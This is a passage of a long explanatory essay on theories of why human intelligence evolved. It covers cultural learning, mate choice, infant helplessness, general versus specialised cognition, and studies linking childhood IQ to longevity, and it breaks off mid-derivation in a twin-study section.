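Getting that fat took many skills. A Netsilik hunter looked for a seal's breathing hole in snow-covered ice and smelled it to check that it was in use. He felt out its shape with a curved piece of antler, covered most of it with snow and tethered a wisp of down over the gap. Then he stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved and he could strike with a detachable harpoon head on a line. He also needed clothes of autumn caribou skin, sewn with needles that made holes narrower than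 the thread. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen, who spent two winters on the island from 1903, learned these skills from the Netsilik and survived.

The comparison is not entirely fair to Franklin's men. They were a large party in a place where people lived in small groups, and lead from their tinned food may have poisoned them. The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a clearer case because they already knew how to live in the Arctic. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of their older, more knowledgeable members. For about 40 years the survivors had no kayaks, fishing spears or bows. They remembered these tools but could not recreate them, and their numbers fell. When Inuit from Baffin Island brought the tools back in about 1862, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once and their population grew.

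Copying can spread through a population without making it better off. Suppose the right technique brings a benefit of 10 units and working it out takes effort equivalent to 3, so that people who learn for themselves gain 7. The first copiers gain nearly 10, so copying spreads. But as it spreads, more people copy from other copiers, and when conditions change, more of them end up with outdated techniques. Copying stops spreading once copiers are right only 70% of the time, because they then also gain 7 on average, the same as everyone gained before copying began.

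Boyd and colleagues describe three ways out of this trap. People can try to solve a problem themselves and copy others only when it is too hard. They can start from an inherited design and make small improvements, which are easier to find than large ones. Or they can copy whoever is most successful, even without knowing which of that person's habits matter. A hunter who copies the thickness, taper and sinew lashing of his uncle's bow will shoot farther even if only the lashing makes a difference.

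If this is right, people should often use good techniques that they don't understand. Fijian women avoid certain fish while pregnant or breastfeeding, which protects them from toxins, but they give different reasons for the taboos. When an adult opens a puzzle box with some pointless steps, children copy every step, while chimpanzees mostly skip the pointless ones. Pinker's account would lead us to expect more understanding than this.

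The cultural account explains human success better than it explains human intelligence. If copying works so well, a good mimic might not need a large brain, although somebody has to produce techniques worth copying. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* concludes from a model that populations with too little ability never come to rely on social learning, because their members' behaviour is too poor a guide. Once there is a large body of know-how, children who remember more of it, or judge better whom to copy, benefit more. Culture could then select for intelligence, but only after some intelligence had already evolved.

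### Toddlers against apes

If people depend on what they learn from others, children should become unusually good at social learning before anything else. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this prediction by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks involved tracking hidden rewards, comparing quantities and using tools. The social tasks involved learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what someone was looking at or trying to do. The table gives the average share of correct responses.

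| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' attention and goals | 65% | 40% | 36% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special social skills, which children use to acquire everything else. On this view, a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities. The equal scores on the physical tasks are evidence that humans do not start out better than apes at every kind of thinking.

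Much of the social gap comes from one task, learning from a demonstration, which took three trials but makes up a third of the social score. Without it the children would average about 68% and the chimpanzees 49%, a gap that is still clear but only about half as large. The children also beat the chimpanzees on three of the four tasks about physical causes, such as judging from a noise which cup held the reward. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that the distinctive human ability might be understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as one kind of hidden cause.

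The comparison has other weaknesses. The experimenters were all human, so only the children were tested by a member of their own species, although Herrmann and colleagues report that earlier studies found no sign that this matters. The children had also been talking for about a year, so some of their social advantage may come from practice with people and language. The experiment cannot separate the effects of that practice from those of an inherited social skill.

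### Intelligence as a display

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller offered a different solution to Wallace's puzzle in *The Mating Mind* (2000). Music, art and wit seem to do little for survival, and Miller proposed that they evolved, like the peacock's tail, because they attracted mates. A large share of human genes are active in the brain, so mutations in many of them can impair it. A quick mind is therefore hard to fake and could be a sign of good genes. If people who chose clever mates had healthier children, intelligence and the preference for it would spread together.

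This theory requires that people can detect intelligence and find it attractive. When researchers ask people to describe an ideal partner, intelligence ranks near the top. But people are often drawn to partners who don't match their stated preferences. An earlier experiment found some sign that women preferred more intelligent men, but only 15 men took part.

*Intelligence can be detected but is not found attractive* (Driebe, Sidari and colleagues, 2021) reports two much larger studies. In the first, researchers gave 88 men intelligence tests, then filmed them reading difficult headlines aloud, miming "bank details" and trying to make the experimenter laugh. 179 women rated photographs and clips of the men. In the second, 763 people went on three-minute speed dates and rated one another. In both studies, raters judged the more intelligent people to be more intelligent, but not more attractive.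 They didn't find them funnier either, which is some evidence against the idea that humour evolved to display intelligence. Raters were attracted to people who *seemed* clever or funny. Gabriela Hofer and her colleagues at the University of Graz found much the same, according to PsyPost's *Intelligence and emotional competence appear to have little influence*.

A preference for intelligence may also have a limit. In a study described by the University of Western Australia, people rated a hypothetical partner more intelligent than 99% of the population as less attractive than one more intelligent than 90%.

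These results are evidence against intelligence as a source of instant attraction. They are weaker evidence about how people chose partners in small groups, where they had known the possible partners for years. Three minutes of conversation is also a poor test of how well someone will solve problems over a lifetime.

Even a clear preference for clever partners would not establish Miller's theory, because a clever partner offers practical help as well as the prospect of good genes. Scientific American reports an experiment in which female parakeets came to prefer males they had seen solve a foraging problem. The females may have been choosing good genes, or a mate who could find food. If early women preferred clever men for being good providers, mate choice strengthened selection for foraging skill and was not a separate reason for intelligence to evolve.

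### Helpless infants

*Extraordinary intelligence and the care of infants* (Piantadosi and Kidd, 2016) proposes a feedback loop. Large-brained babies have to be born early to fit through the birth canal. Babies born early are more helpless, so keeping them alive takes more intelligent parents. More intelligent parents have larger brains, and so do their babies, who must be born earlier still.

Their model gives each child two hurdles. The chance of surviving birth falls sharply if the baby's head has a radius of more than about 5.5 centimetres. The chance of then surviving to maturity is

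P = e^(−Mγ/I)

where *M* is the number of months from birth to maturity, *I* is the parents' intelligence and γ sets how dangerous life is. With γ at 0.4, as in the main simulation, and *M* at 10, a child whose parents have an intelligence of 8.4 on the model's scale survives 62% of the time. If the parents are half as intelligent, the figure is 39%. A smaller head makes birth safer, but it goes with lower intelligence and so makes childhood more dangerous. Which effect wins depends on where a population starts. Simulated populations with large brains and early births moved towards ever larger brains and earlier births, while those with late births tended to evolve smaller brains.

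The other theories don't easily explain why insects, reptiles and fish never evolved intelligence like ours, despite having had much more time. This theory's answer is that the loop doesn't arise in animals that lay eggs, because their young don't have to pass through a birth canal with a mostly formed skull. To test the theory, Piantadosi and Kidd compared 23 groups of non-human primates, using age at weaning as a measure of how long infants stay helpless. Primates that weaned later scored higher on tests of intelligence, and the link remained after allowing for brain size and shared ancestry.

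In a commentary, *Thank Your Intelligent Mother for Your Big Brain* (2016), the anthropologist Holly Dunsworth disputes several of the steps. She points out that human pregnancy is long for a primate of our size. Human babies are born with only about 30% of their adult brain size, but chimpanzees are born with only about 40%, even though the chimpanzee birth canal is not a tight fit. The limit on pregnancy may instead be how much energy a mother can supply to the foetus. Humans also wean early for an ape of their size, at two and a half to three years, so they don't fit the pattern that supports the theory in other primates. And nobody has shown that human parenting demands special intelligence.

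The foraging theory would also predict late weaning among primates if young apes need years to learn to feed themselves. Piantadosi and Kidd's model can't test that possibility because it leaves out most of childhood. It counts a child as mature when its head reaches 99% of adult size, which happens about 20 months after conception on the growth curve they used. They describe their theory as tentative and accept that something else, perhaps one of the other proposed drivers, must first have brought our ancestors to the point where the loop could start.

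### Whether the benefits add up

Selection acts on a trait's total effect on fitness, so these explanations need not be rivals, though researchers often present them that way. Suppose a larger brain reduces fitness by 3%, while better foraging and better alliances each raise it by 2%. Neither benefit alone would outweigh the loss, but together they leave a net gain of 1%. It would then make no sense to ask which was the real cause, since brains would not have grown without both.

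The benefits may also depend on one another. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) argues that the foraging way of life, with its division of labour and frequent movement between camps, created the social networks in which complex culture could evolve. Herrmann and colleagues mention that human social skills may have evolved to support cooperative hunting or gathering. In either case, foraging made social intelligence more valuable, so foraging and social life are parts of the same explanation.

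Comparisons between species can partly test whether diet and social life affect brain size independently. If they do, a switch to eating leaves should shrink the brain by the same proportion whatever the mating system. Grabowski and colleagues estimate a reduction of almost 50% where both sexes have several mates and 36% where females live apart within a male's range. The margins of error are so wide that the true figures could be equal or very different.

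A better test would follow people within one foraging society, measuring their ability and recording the food they acquire, the help they receive, their partners and the survival of their children. If abler people had more allies only because they had more meat to share, they would have no more allies than others who brought home the same amount. If they still had more, alliances would be a separate benefit of ability. If ability helped most among people who had both plenty of food and many allies, the benefits would reinforce each other. However, as the invented figures for survival showed, detecting effects of a realistic size could require tens of thousands of people, so the test may never be practical with foragers alone.

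Adding the benefits together also assumes that the same ability helps people find tubers, deal with rivals, learn from teachers and care for babies. If each problem had its own specialised mechanism, a better memory for fruit trees would not help a person manage alliances, and selection could improve either mechanism without making people more intelligent overall.

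## One general ability or many specialised ones

In the earlier example, better foraging and better alliances together made up for the disadvantages of a larger brain because the same brain served both purposes. If each task instead needed its own mechanism, and each mechanism raised fitness by 2% through better performance but lowered it by 3% through its disadvantages, neither would spread. If the disadvantages lowered fitness by only 1%, both would spread, but each because of its own task. The broad view of why intelligence evolved therefore depends on how much different tasks rely on the same mental mechanisms.

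### Reasoning that can be applied to anything

Pinker argues that humans occupy a "cognitive niche", a term he takes from John Tooby and Irven DeVore. Apart from fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism, which has evolved defences such as speed, armour or poison. People can work out a way round these defences in an afternoon, whereas other animals overcome them by evolving over many generations.

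One of Pinker's examples is the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of South America. The hunters recognised an occupied burrow by the insects around its entrance, filled it with smoke from old termite nests and sealed the other exits. They listened for movement and dug, but found nothing. One man tied a knot in a vine and pushed it down the tunnel, twirling it so that the others could hear where the knot was. He then laid the vine along the ground in the same direction to see how the tunnel ran. They dug again and found the armadillo. The hunt drew on knowledge of animals, smoke, sound and distance, and on the hunters telling one another what they heard.

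Pinker argues that reasoning, language and cooperation each make the other two more valuable. Teaching someone to fish, unlike giving them a fish, leaves the giver with as much as before. Know-how is therefore ideal for exchanging favours, because it can help the receiver a lot at little loss to the giver. Language also lets other people benefit from one person's discovery. If Pinker is right, a small improvement in reasoning helped our ancestors more than it would have helped a solitary animal.

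This theory does not require a single general ability. Pinker thinks people have separate intuitive theories of objects, places, living things and minds. The general part is the ability to combine these theories and apply them to new subjects by metaphor, which is his answer to Wallace's puzzle about mathematics. English speakers say that a messenger went from Paris to Istanbul, that an inheritance went to Fred and that a meeting went from three to four. The metaphors keep the logic of movement as well as the words. If something moved from one place to another, it is no longer at the first place, and if Michael gave something to Lisa, Michael no longer owns it. An object's position can thus stand for the value of a variable, and a push for any cause. Pinker regards variables and causes as the basic elements of scientific thinking.

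Children make metaphors they can't have heard from adults, such as asking for some reading "behind the dinner". Experiments have also found that spatial reasoning interferes with thinking about time and possession. So people probably reuse spatial thinking for other subjects. But the ability to see the same structure in a journey and an inheritance is itself very general, and Pinker's examples don't explain how it evolved.

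Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, argue that general mechanisms evolved to deal with novelty. A specialised mechanism can evolve only if the same problem, with the same clues to its solution, recurs over many generations, so none can have evolved for a new problem. They point out that climate swings over the past million years turned forest into dry steppe and back, sometimes within decades, and that the largest increases in human brain size coincided with the largest swings. The timing is weak evidence, since many animals lived through the same swings without evolving anything like human intelligence.

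Their animal evidence is more direct. The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from perches on long strings, a problem that ravens do not meet in the wild. Some ravens solved it without gradual trial and error. They pulled up a length of string with the beak, held it down with a foot and pulled again. They did not pull up strings that held rocks. Although each movement may be innate, the ravens combined them in a new sequence.

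On the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson suggests how a brain could become general without any general mechanism. Single-celled organisms can live in varied conditions partly because they make many more enzymes than they need in any one place. The surplus also helps them evolve, because there are many ways to do the same job and a random change is less likely to ruin everything. In his toy problem, four logic gates can produce every required output, but blind search finds new circuits easily only when there are sixteen. A brain might likewise contain a very large set of tools, along with simple ways of searching for useful combinations. Evolution, individual learning and culture could each do part of the searching.

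Hanson notes that people use less of the brain as they master a task, and that some people function well after losing half of it. Both facts fit a brain with surplus tools, but also one with a flexible general learning process. Tool reuse is the part of the proposal that matters for explaining why intelligence evolved. A tool that helped people deal with both armadillos and allies would provide benefits in both cases, even if it did only one small job in each.

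### Too many possibilities

Cosmides and Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, make the best-known case for specialised mechanisms in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*. They start from the number of possibilities a general problem-solver has to consider. With ten possible actions at each of six steps, there are a million plans. If built-in knowledge rules out all but two actions at each step, 64 plans remain. They argue that an animal without such knowledge would still be searching when it needed to act.

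Different problems also have different standards of success. The features that make a good meal don't help in choosing a mate, and a newborn animal can't learn from experience alone which outcomes to want. Cosmides and Tooby compare the mind to the body, which has one organ to pump blood and another to remove poisons. They also cite research showing that some autistic people with normal IQs can say which sweet a character is looking at but not which one the character wants, although most three-year-olds can do both. Understanding other people evidently takes more than general reasoning ability.

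Yet Cosmides and Tooby accept that people can solve new problems. They distinguish dedicated intelligence, which solves a fixed set of problems well, from improvisational intelligence, which uses temporary or local facts to solve new ones. Dedicated intelligence lets a desert ant walk straight home after a winding search for food. !Kung hunters in southern Africa use improvisational intelligence when they poison arrows with the larvae of a local beetle. No mechanism could have evolved specifically for that beetle, because most people have never lived near it.

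They call improvisational intelligence an enigma and offer a partial solution. A mind with many specialised mechanisms can view one situation in many ways, for example by treating a man as a heavy object, an animal, someone with beliefs and somebody's son. These categories are old, but combining them in a new way can produce a new plan. General rules of inference can then work safely because the specialised mechanisms have already narrowed the search. The mind must also keep track of where each fact applies, since "the mushrooms are edible" may be true here but false, and deadly to act on, three miles away. As a by-product, a system that can pursue any intermediate goal on the way to food or safety can also pursue goals that have nothing to do with survival, such as winning at chess.

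Chiappe and MacDonald agree that a purely general mind could not have evolved. They think motives solve much of the problem. Hunger makes most possible actions irrelevant and signals when a child has succeeded in getting food, but leaves the child free to use any method that works. They also object that keeping track of where facts apply is itself a general ability, because it works on mushrooms, rumours and mathematical assumptions. That objection seems right, and it narrows the dispute considerably. Both sides believe in specialised mechanisms and in some ability to combine their results, but they disagree about how much of human thinking each explains.

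Tooby (2015) made the stronger claim in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* that any program that makes someone intelligent about one thing makes them stupid about others. He concluded that AI researchers would never find a master algorithm for general intelligence. Developers have since used broadly similar training methods to build language models that translate, write software and prove theorems, which counts heavily against the strong form of the claim. It is weaker evidence about evolution, because these models learn from huge amounts of text in which people have already picked out much of what matters.

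### Detecting cheaters

The most famous evidence for a specialised reasoning mechanism comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose the cards that could disprove the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Usually about one person in ten gets it right. Many choose the 4, which can't break the rule whatever is on the back.

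People do far better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19 and each of the four cards shows a person's drink or age. About three-quarters correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Familiarity might explain this, so in 1989 Cosmides tested invented rules, such as one that only men with a facial tattoo may eat cassava root. Again about three-quarters succeeded. When she reversed the rule to "a man with a tattoo eats cassava root", most people still looked for men without a tattoo who ate it, although logic now required checking different cards. Cosmides concluded that people were using an evolved mechanism for detecting cheaters, those who take a benefit without meeting its condition.

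Critics found similar improvements without any cheating. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had already shown in 1985 that about 60% of people succeed with an abstract permission rule, which says only that an action requires a precondition. Ken Manktelow and David Over found that people also do well with rules about danger, such as wearing rubber gloves to clean up blood. Cosmides and Tooby replied that avoiding hazards has its own mechanism. A later study described a man with brain damage who was much worse at detecting cheaters than at detecting people who ignored a precaution, which is useful evidence that the two abilities are separate, though from only one patient.

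The versions of the puzzle also set different tasks, because the letter rule is a statement that may be false, whereas the drinking rule is an instruction that someone may disobey. Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto showed in 1995 that people do well even with ordinary factual statements if the story makes a counterexample easy to think of and worth looking for. The Wason results show that content strongly affects reasoning, which we would not expect if people reasoned purely abstractly. They do not establish that the effect comes from an evolved mechanism for detecting cheaters, because children also get years of practice with permissions and broken promises, which could explain it too.

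Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) point out in *The evolution of general intelligence* that a skill learned slowly can become as fast, effortless and automatic as an evolved mechanism. They call evolved mechanisms primary modules and these learned skills secondary modules. Experienced chess players, for example, see good moves at a glance. Some chimpanzees from tool-using groups automatically see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other groups do not. Speed and ease are therefore poor evidence that selection, rather than practice, produced a mechanism for a particular task.

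### Whether g is an adaptation to novelty

The psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa tried to fit general intelligence into the specialised view. In a 2004 paper, he argued that evolved mechanisms handled nearly all the problems of ancestral life, such as finding mates and raising children. He proposed that *g* evolved to handle the rare new problems, such as lightning setting fire to the trees near a camp, and gives no advantage with familiar ones. If so, its benefits would not have added up across many parts of ancestral life.

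One difficulty is that new problems have nothing in common except that they are new. A mechanism that can cope with fires, floods and unfamiliar animals must be able to use information of almost any kind, which is what most researchers mean by a general mechanism. The evidence also goes against Kanazawa's prediction about familiar problems. Burkart and colleagues cite research by Scott Barry Kaufman and others, who used versions of Wason's puzzle about cheating and danger and found that general intelligence predicts how well people reason even about evolutionarily familiar matters.

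Denny Borsboom and Conor Dolan raised a more basic objection in 2006. *g* summarises differences between people, whereas an adaptation is something that individuals have because selection favoured it. If everyone in a population had exactly the same mental abilities, nobody would score above anyone else, so there would be no correlations between tests and no *g*, yet everyone could still reason about a fire. The ability to reason might therefore well be an adaptation even though *g*, a statistical pattern, is not. This objection leaves open whether reasoning evolved to deal with novelty, as Chiappe and MacDonald believe.

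### Comparisons with other animals

If abilities evolved separately, a species that is good at one thing need not be good at others. Reader, Hager and Laland tested this across 62 primate species in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence* (2011), using more than 4,000 articles published over 75 years. They counted reports of innovation, social learning, tool use and extracting hidden food, and took counts of deception from an earlier collection. Because well-studied species would have more reports, they corrected the counts for the amount of research on each species.

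All five measures correlated positively, with coefficients between 0.51 and 0.74. A single component explained 65% of the variation, compared with about 20% if the measures had been unrelated. Related species may resemble each other because they inherited the same traits, so Reader and colleagues allowed for ancestry, and the component still explained 53%. Species with higher scores on it also did better in laboratory tests. High scores seem to have evolved at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes. Species with higher scores did not tend to live in larger groups, which is some evidence against social life as the main driver, though group size is a crude measure of social complexity.

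Counts of this kind can depend heavily on a few animals. According to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans and capuchins account for 96% of recorded cases of primate tool use. Reader and colleagues found equivalent results without the great apes, so the pattern does not depend on apes alone. Deception fitted the pattern least well. When they allowed for ancestry and added diet and group size to the analysis, deception was partly linked to group size as well as to the other abilities. A social ability could therefore have evolved separately to some extent.

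These results are hard to reconcile with a mind made of mechanisms that evolve independently. But correlations across species do not show that the abilities share a mechanism. Mammals with larger hearts also have larger livers, though the two are separate organs. Reader and colleagues acknowledge that separate mechanisms could have evolved together.

Tests of many individuals within one species are more comparable to the human evidence. Burkart and colleagues review studies in which researchers gave mice up to eight tasks, such as learning a maze, telling smells apart and learning to avoid danger. A general factor usually explained 30% to 40% of the variation. Mice with high scores were also better at inferring the meaning of a new item by exclusion, a task outside the original set. Not every study found a general factor, but the evidence from rodents is fairly consistent.

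Studies of great apes disagree about whether a general factor exists. An analysis of the scores of the chimpanzees and toddlers that Herrmann and colleagues had tested found two factors in the chimpanzees and three in the children, with no sign of a single general one. A later study gave 99 other chimpanzees most of the same tasks and did find a general factor, with genetic differences accounting for an estimated 53% or so of its variation. The choice of tasks and statistical method may explain the disagreement. For other animals, the samples are often tiny. A general factor predicted mating success in a study of 21 bowerbirds, but a study of 11 found no such link.

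Burkart and colleagues conclude that many animals have both general intelligence and specialised mechanisms. They think social learning made general intelligence worth having, because a young animal that watches what successful adults do has far fewer possibilities to explore. *Coexistence of general intelligence and specialized modules* (2017) also supports a mixture. Buskell and Halina, in *Domains of generality*, object that Burkart and colleagues describe general intelligence in several ways that are not equivalent. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, argue that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction and that nobody can infer from it how a mental process works or evolved. A simple calculation shows that their criticism is correct about the correlations by themselves.

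### Why scores can correlate without a single ability

Suppose the mind contains 100 independent processes of equal weight, and each test uses 30 of them, chosen at random. A person's score is the sum of their abilities on those 30. Each process in one test has a 30% chance of also being in another, so two tests share nine processes on average. The expected correlation between them is the shared fraction, 9/30, or 0.30. All the tests correlate positively even though no process is used in every test and ability at one process doesn't predict ability at another.

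The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this argument in 1916. It works just as well when tests draw on different numbers of processes. If one test uses *a* of the 100 and another uses *b*, the expected correlation is

r = √(a/100) × √(b/100)

Tests that use 64 and 49 processes should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on a single general factor should also correlate at 0.56, so we can't tell from the correlations which explanation is right. The size of the general factor doesn't distinguish between the explanations either. In ten tests that all correlate at 0.30, the largest component explains 37% of the variation, close to the figure of about 40% that Burkart and colleagues give as typical for people. The same caution applies to AI systems, whose scores on different benchmarks also correlate.

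Real tests draw on some processes more often than others, and Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016 to identify which ones they share. According to the theory, nearly all difficult tests require people to control their attention and keep information in mind, while only some require mental rotation or a large vocabulary. The shared processes also limit performance, so someone who keeps forgetting the rule of a puzzle will fail to solve it however well they can picture shapes.

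Several findings support this theory. Chiappe and MacDonald report correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 between reasoning and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. They also describe people with frontal-lobe damage who scored 20 to 60 points lower on a test of new problems than healthy people with similar acquired knowledge. The best evidence that the link is causal comes from mice, whose general factor scores rose after working memory training. Burkart and colleagues report that the effect was smaller when the training demanded less selective attention. Similar training has given mixed results in people.

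Mutualism offers another explanation, in which abilities start out independent and help one another grow. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more explanations, and a child who reasons better can guess the meanings of more words. In a simplified version with two abilities, their final levels are

x₁ = K₁ + m x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + m x₁

Here K₁ and K₂ are the levels each ability would reach alone, and *m* is how much each helps the other. If K₁ and K₂ are unrelated and vary equally, the final levels have a correlation of 2m/(1 + m²), which is 0.38 when *m* is 0.2. Han van der Maas and colleagues developed the full theory, with many abilities, in 2006. Burkart and colleagues point out that it could also apply to differences between species, because larger brains take longer to mature, which gives abilities more time to help one another.

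Selection would act differently in each case. The table shows what would happen if a mutation improved one process or ability in an animal that faces ten important tasks.

| Explanation of the correlations | Tasks the mutation would improve |
|---|---|
| One general process | All ten |
| Random sampling, 30 processes of 100 | About three |
| Process overlap | Most of the difficult ones if it improves attention or working memory, but few if it improves a specialised process |
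| Mutualism | One directly, and others slightly as the animal grows up |
| Separate mechanisms with nothing in common | One |

If the mutation raised fitness by 0.1% through each task it improved, the total would be about 1% with a general process, 0.3% with random sampling and 0.1% with fully separate mechanisms. Benefits can therefore add up without a single general ability if tasks share some processes. Evidence on working memory makes such sharing likely for tasks that require planning or reasoning about something new. It is much less likely for tasks such as recognising a face, where a specialised mechanism can do most of the processing.

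How far this applies to ancestral life is uncertain, because the human tests mostly use words, numbers and shapes. Tracking an antelope and judging whether an ally will keep a promise surely both require keeping several possibilities in mind. But nobody has measured tracking, bargaining and infant care in the same large group of foragers to see how strongly the three skills correlate.

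## Whether intelligence protects health and lengthens life

Nobody has measured how much intelligence helped ancestral foragers to survive, but several countries have both old test scores and records of who later died. Researchers in cognitive epidemiology, the field that compares the two, have repeatedly found that children who do well on intelligence tests tend to live longer. This supports the broad view of why intelligence evolved only if intelligence itself keeps people alive and also did so before hospitals, salaries and cigarettes existed.

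### How strongly test scores predict survival

*Intelligence in youth and all-cause-mortality* (Calvin, Deary and colleagues, 2011) combined 16 studies of people who had taken intelligence tests in childhood or youth. Of the 1,107,022 people, 22,453 died during follow-ups of 17 to 69 years. People who scored one standard deviation higher, or about 15 IQ points, had a 24% lower death rate. This is a hazard ratio of 0.76, the death rate of the higher scorers divided by that of the lower scorers. The figure was similar for men and women.

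A 24% lower death rate is not a 24% longer life, although Khan, Lkhagva and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic association of intelligence with longevity in Drosophila melanogaster*, describe the result that way in introducing a study of fruit flies. In rich countries, an adult's yearly risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. If one group's death rate is *h* times another's at every age, its members face the risks of people who are younger by

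8 × log₂(1/h) years

When *h* is 0.76, the difference is 3.2 years. A 24% longer life would add about 19 years to a life of 80.

*Intelligence and life expectancy in late adulthood* (Sánchez-Izquierdo, Fernández-Ballesteros and colleagues, 2023) added six newer studies and found a hazard ratio of 0.78. The link between intelligence and survival was stronger in studies that ended before participants reached an average age of 65 (0.75) than in those that ended later (0.82).

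The most detailed evidence comes from Scotland, where nearly every 11-year-old at school took the same test on 4 June 1947. Calvin, Batty and colleagues (*Childhood intelligence in relation to major causes of death*, 2017) followed 65,765 of these children for up to 68 years, during which 25,979 died. The table gives the hazard ratio for each standard deviation of test score and the range in which the true figure probably lies.

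| Cause of death | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory disease | 0.72 | 0.70–0.74 |
| Coronary heart disease | 0.75 | 0.73–0.77 |
| Stroke | 0.76 | 0.73–0.79 |
| Injury | 0.81 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Smoking-related cancers | 0.82 | 0.80–0.84 |
| Digestive disease | 0.82 | 0.79–0.86 |
| Dementia | 0.84 | 0.78–0.90 |
| Suicide | 0.87 | 0.74–1.02 |
| Other cancers | 0.96 | 0.93–1.00 |

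*Childhood IQ and survival to 79*, which uses the same survey, reports that death rates mostly fell with each step up in score across the whole range, so a few children with very low scores do not account for the pattern. It also reports a stronger link for deaths before 65.

Early deaths matter most for evolution because they can prevent people from having children or leave young children without a parent. *Cognitive function in adolescence and the risk for premature diabetes* covers 2.3 million Israelis who took a cognitive test at ages 16 to 19, before military service. Half of them were followed for 19 years or less. The lowest-scoring fifth died at 1.84 times the rate of the highest-scoring fifth. Adjusting for schooling, weight, neighbourhood and other factors narrowed the gap. Only 1.4% of the group died, so even a large difference in death rates affected few families. The same ratio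 would matter far more in a population where many young adults die.

Intelligence does not protect people in every environment. Ian Deary's *Intelligence, health and death* (2005) describes an earlier survey of Scottish children born in 1921. Among those from Aberdeen, girls who scored 15 points lower than others were 71% as likely to live to 76. For boys, the figure was 83%. The gap was apparently smaller for boys because the men who died on active service in the Second World War had high average scores.

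### Why intelligent people might live longer

One explanation is that intelligent people make better decisions about their health. Deary discusses a proposal by Linda Gottfredson, an American researcher, that staying healthy is a never-ending mental task. People have to judge risks, notice early symptoms and take medicines correctly. Smoking is a good test of this explanation. Most smokers born in 1921 started before anyone had told them of the danger, and childhood IQ did not predict who took it up. But as health warnings spread, those with higher scores were more likely to stop.

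This is good evidence that understanding played a part, because a generally healthier body would not explain why the difference appeared only after the warnings. In the Scottish data, test scores also predicted deaths from smoking-related cancers much better than deaths from other cancers, which fits this explanation. Although cigarettes are new, people have long learned about dangers from others and changed their habits in response.

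Intelligence may also lengthen life by leading to safer jobs and higher incomes. In the 2011 meta-analysis, adjusting for adult social position reduced the link between intelligence and survival by 34%, and adjusting for education reduced it by 54%. These figures are hard to interpret. If intelligent children stay in school longer and therefore learn to avoid illness, education is part of how intelligence protects them, and adjusting for it makes intelligence seem less protective than it is. Adjusting for education is right if it instead reflects something else, such as ambitious parents.

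Intelligence might also predict survival because illness or poverty early in life harms both the brain and the rest of the body. A baby who grows poorly in the womb may have a lower IQ and, decades later, a weaker heart. In the meta-analysis, adjusting for parents' social position made almost no difference to the link between intelligence and survival, but a father's occupation is a crude measure of childhood conditions.

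*Intelligence and all-cause mortality in the 6-Day Sample* (Iveson, Čukić and colleagues, 2017) avoided that problem by comparing siblings. It followed 727 members of the Scottish survey and 1,580 of their younger siblings, who all took the same type of IQ test at about 11. The hazard ratio for death per standard deviation increase in IQ was 0.76 before adjusting for family and 0.79 after. Factors that siblings share, such as their parents' income, education and neighbourhood, therefore explain little of the link. But siblings do not share a pregnancy or every childhood illness. They also share only about half of the genes that differ between people, so the remaining link could still be genetic.

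The genetic explanation that matters most for evolution is system integrity, the idea that a high test score is a sign of a well-functioning body. On this view, the same gene variants help the brain, heart, lungs and immune system work well. If this is the whole explanation, intelligence may have been only a by-product of selection against poor health.

*Reaction times match IQ for major causes of mortality* reports that reaction speed predicts death from major causes about as well as IQ does. This is evidence for system integrity because pressing a button quickly takes little knowledge or judgement, so better health decisions don't obviously explain the result. But the evidence is only suggestive, since people with fast reactions also tend to be more intelligent, and illness can slow reactions.

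### What twins can show

*The association between intelligence and lifespan is mostly genetic* (Arden, Luciano and colleagues, 2015) used twins to estimate how much of the link comes from genes. Identical twins share all their genes, so differences between them come from experience or chance. Fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary, so they also differ for genetic reasons. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home. If genes produce the link, the more intelligent twin should tend to live longer in fraternal pairs but not in identical ones.

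Arden and colleagues studied 1,407 twin pairs from the United States, Sweden and Denmark in which at least one twin had died. If the other was still alive, they estimated that twin's lifespan from life tables. Across all the twins, intelligence and lifespan had a correlation of only 0.12. They also calculated how much the difference in lifespan within a pair increased with the difference in intelligence. The slope was 0.25 in fraternal pairs but 0.04 in identical pairs, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

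A simple calculation shows how such slopes lead to an estimate of the genetic share. Let A be the part of the link that comes from genes, and E the part that comes from experiences the twins did not share. The link between differences is then

- 2E in identical pairs, because their genes do not differ
- A + 2E in fraternal pairs, because half of the genetic part remains for each twin

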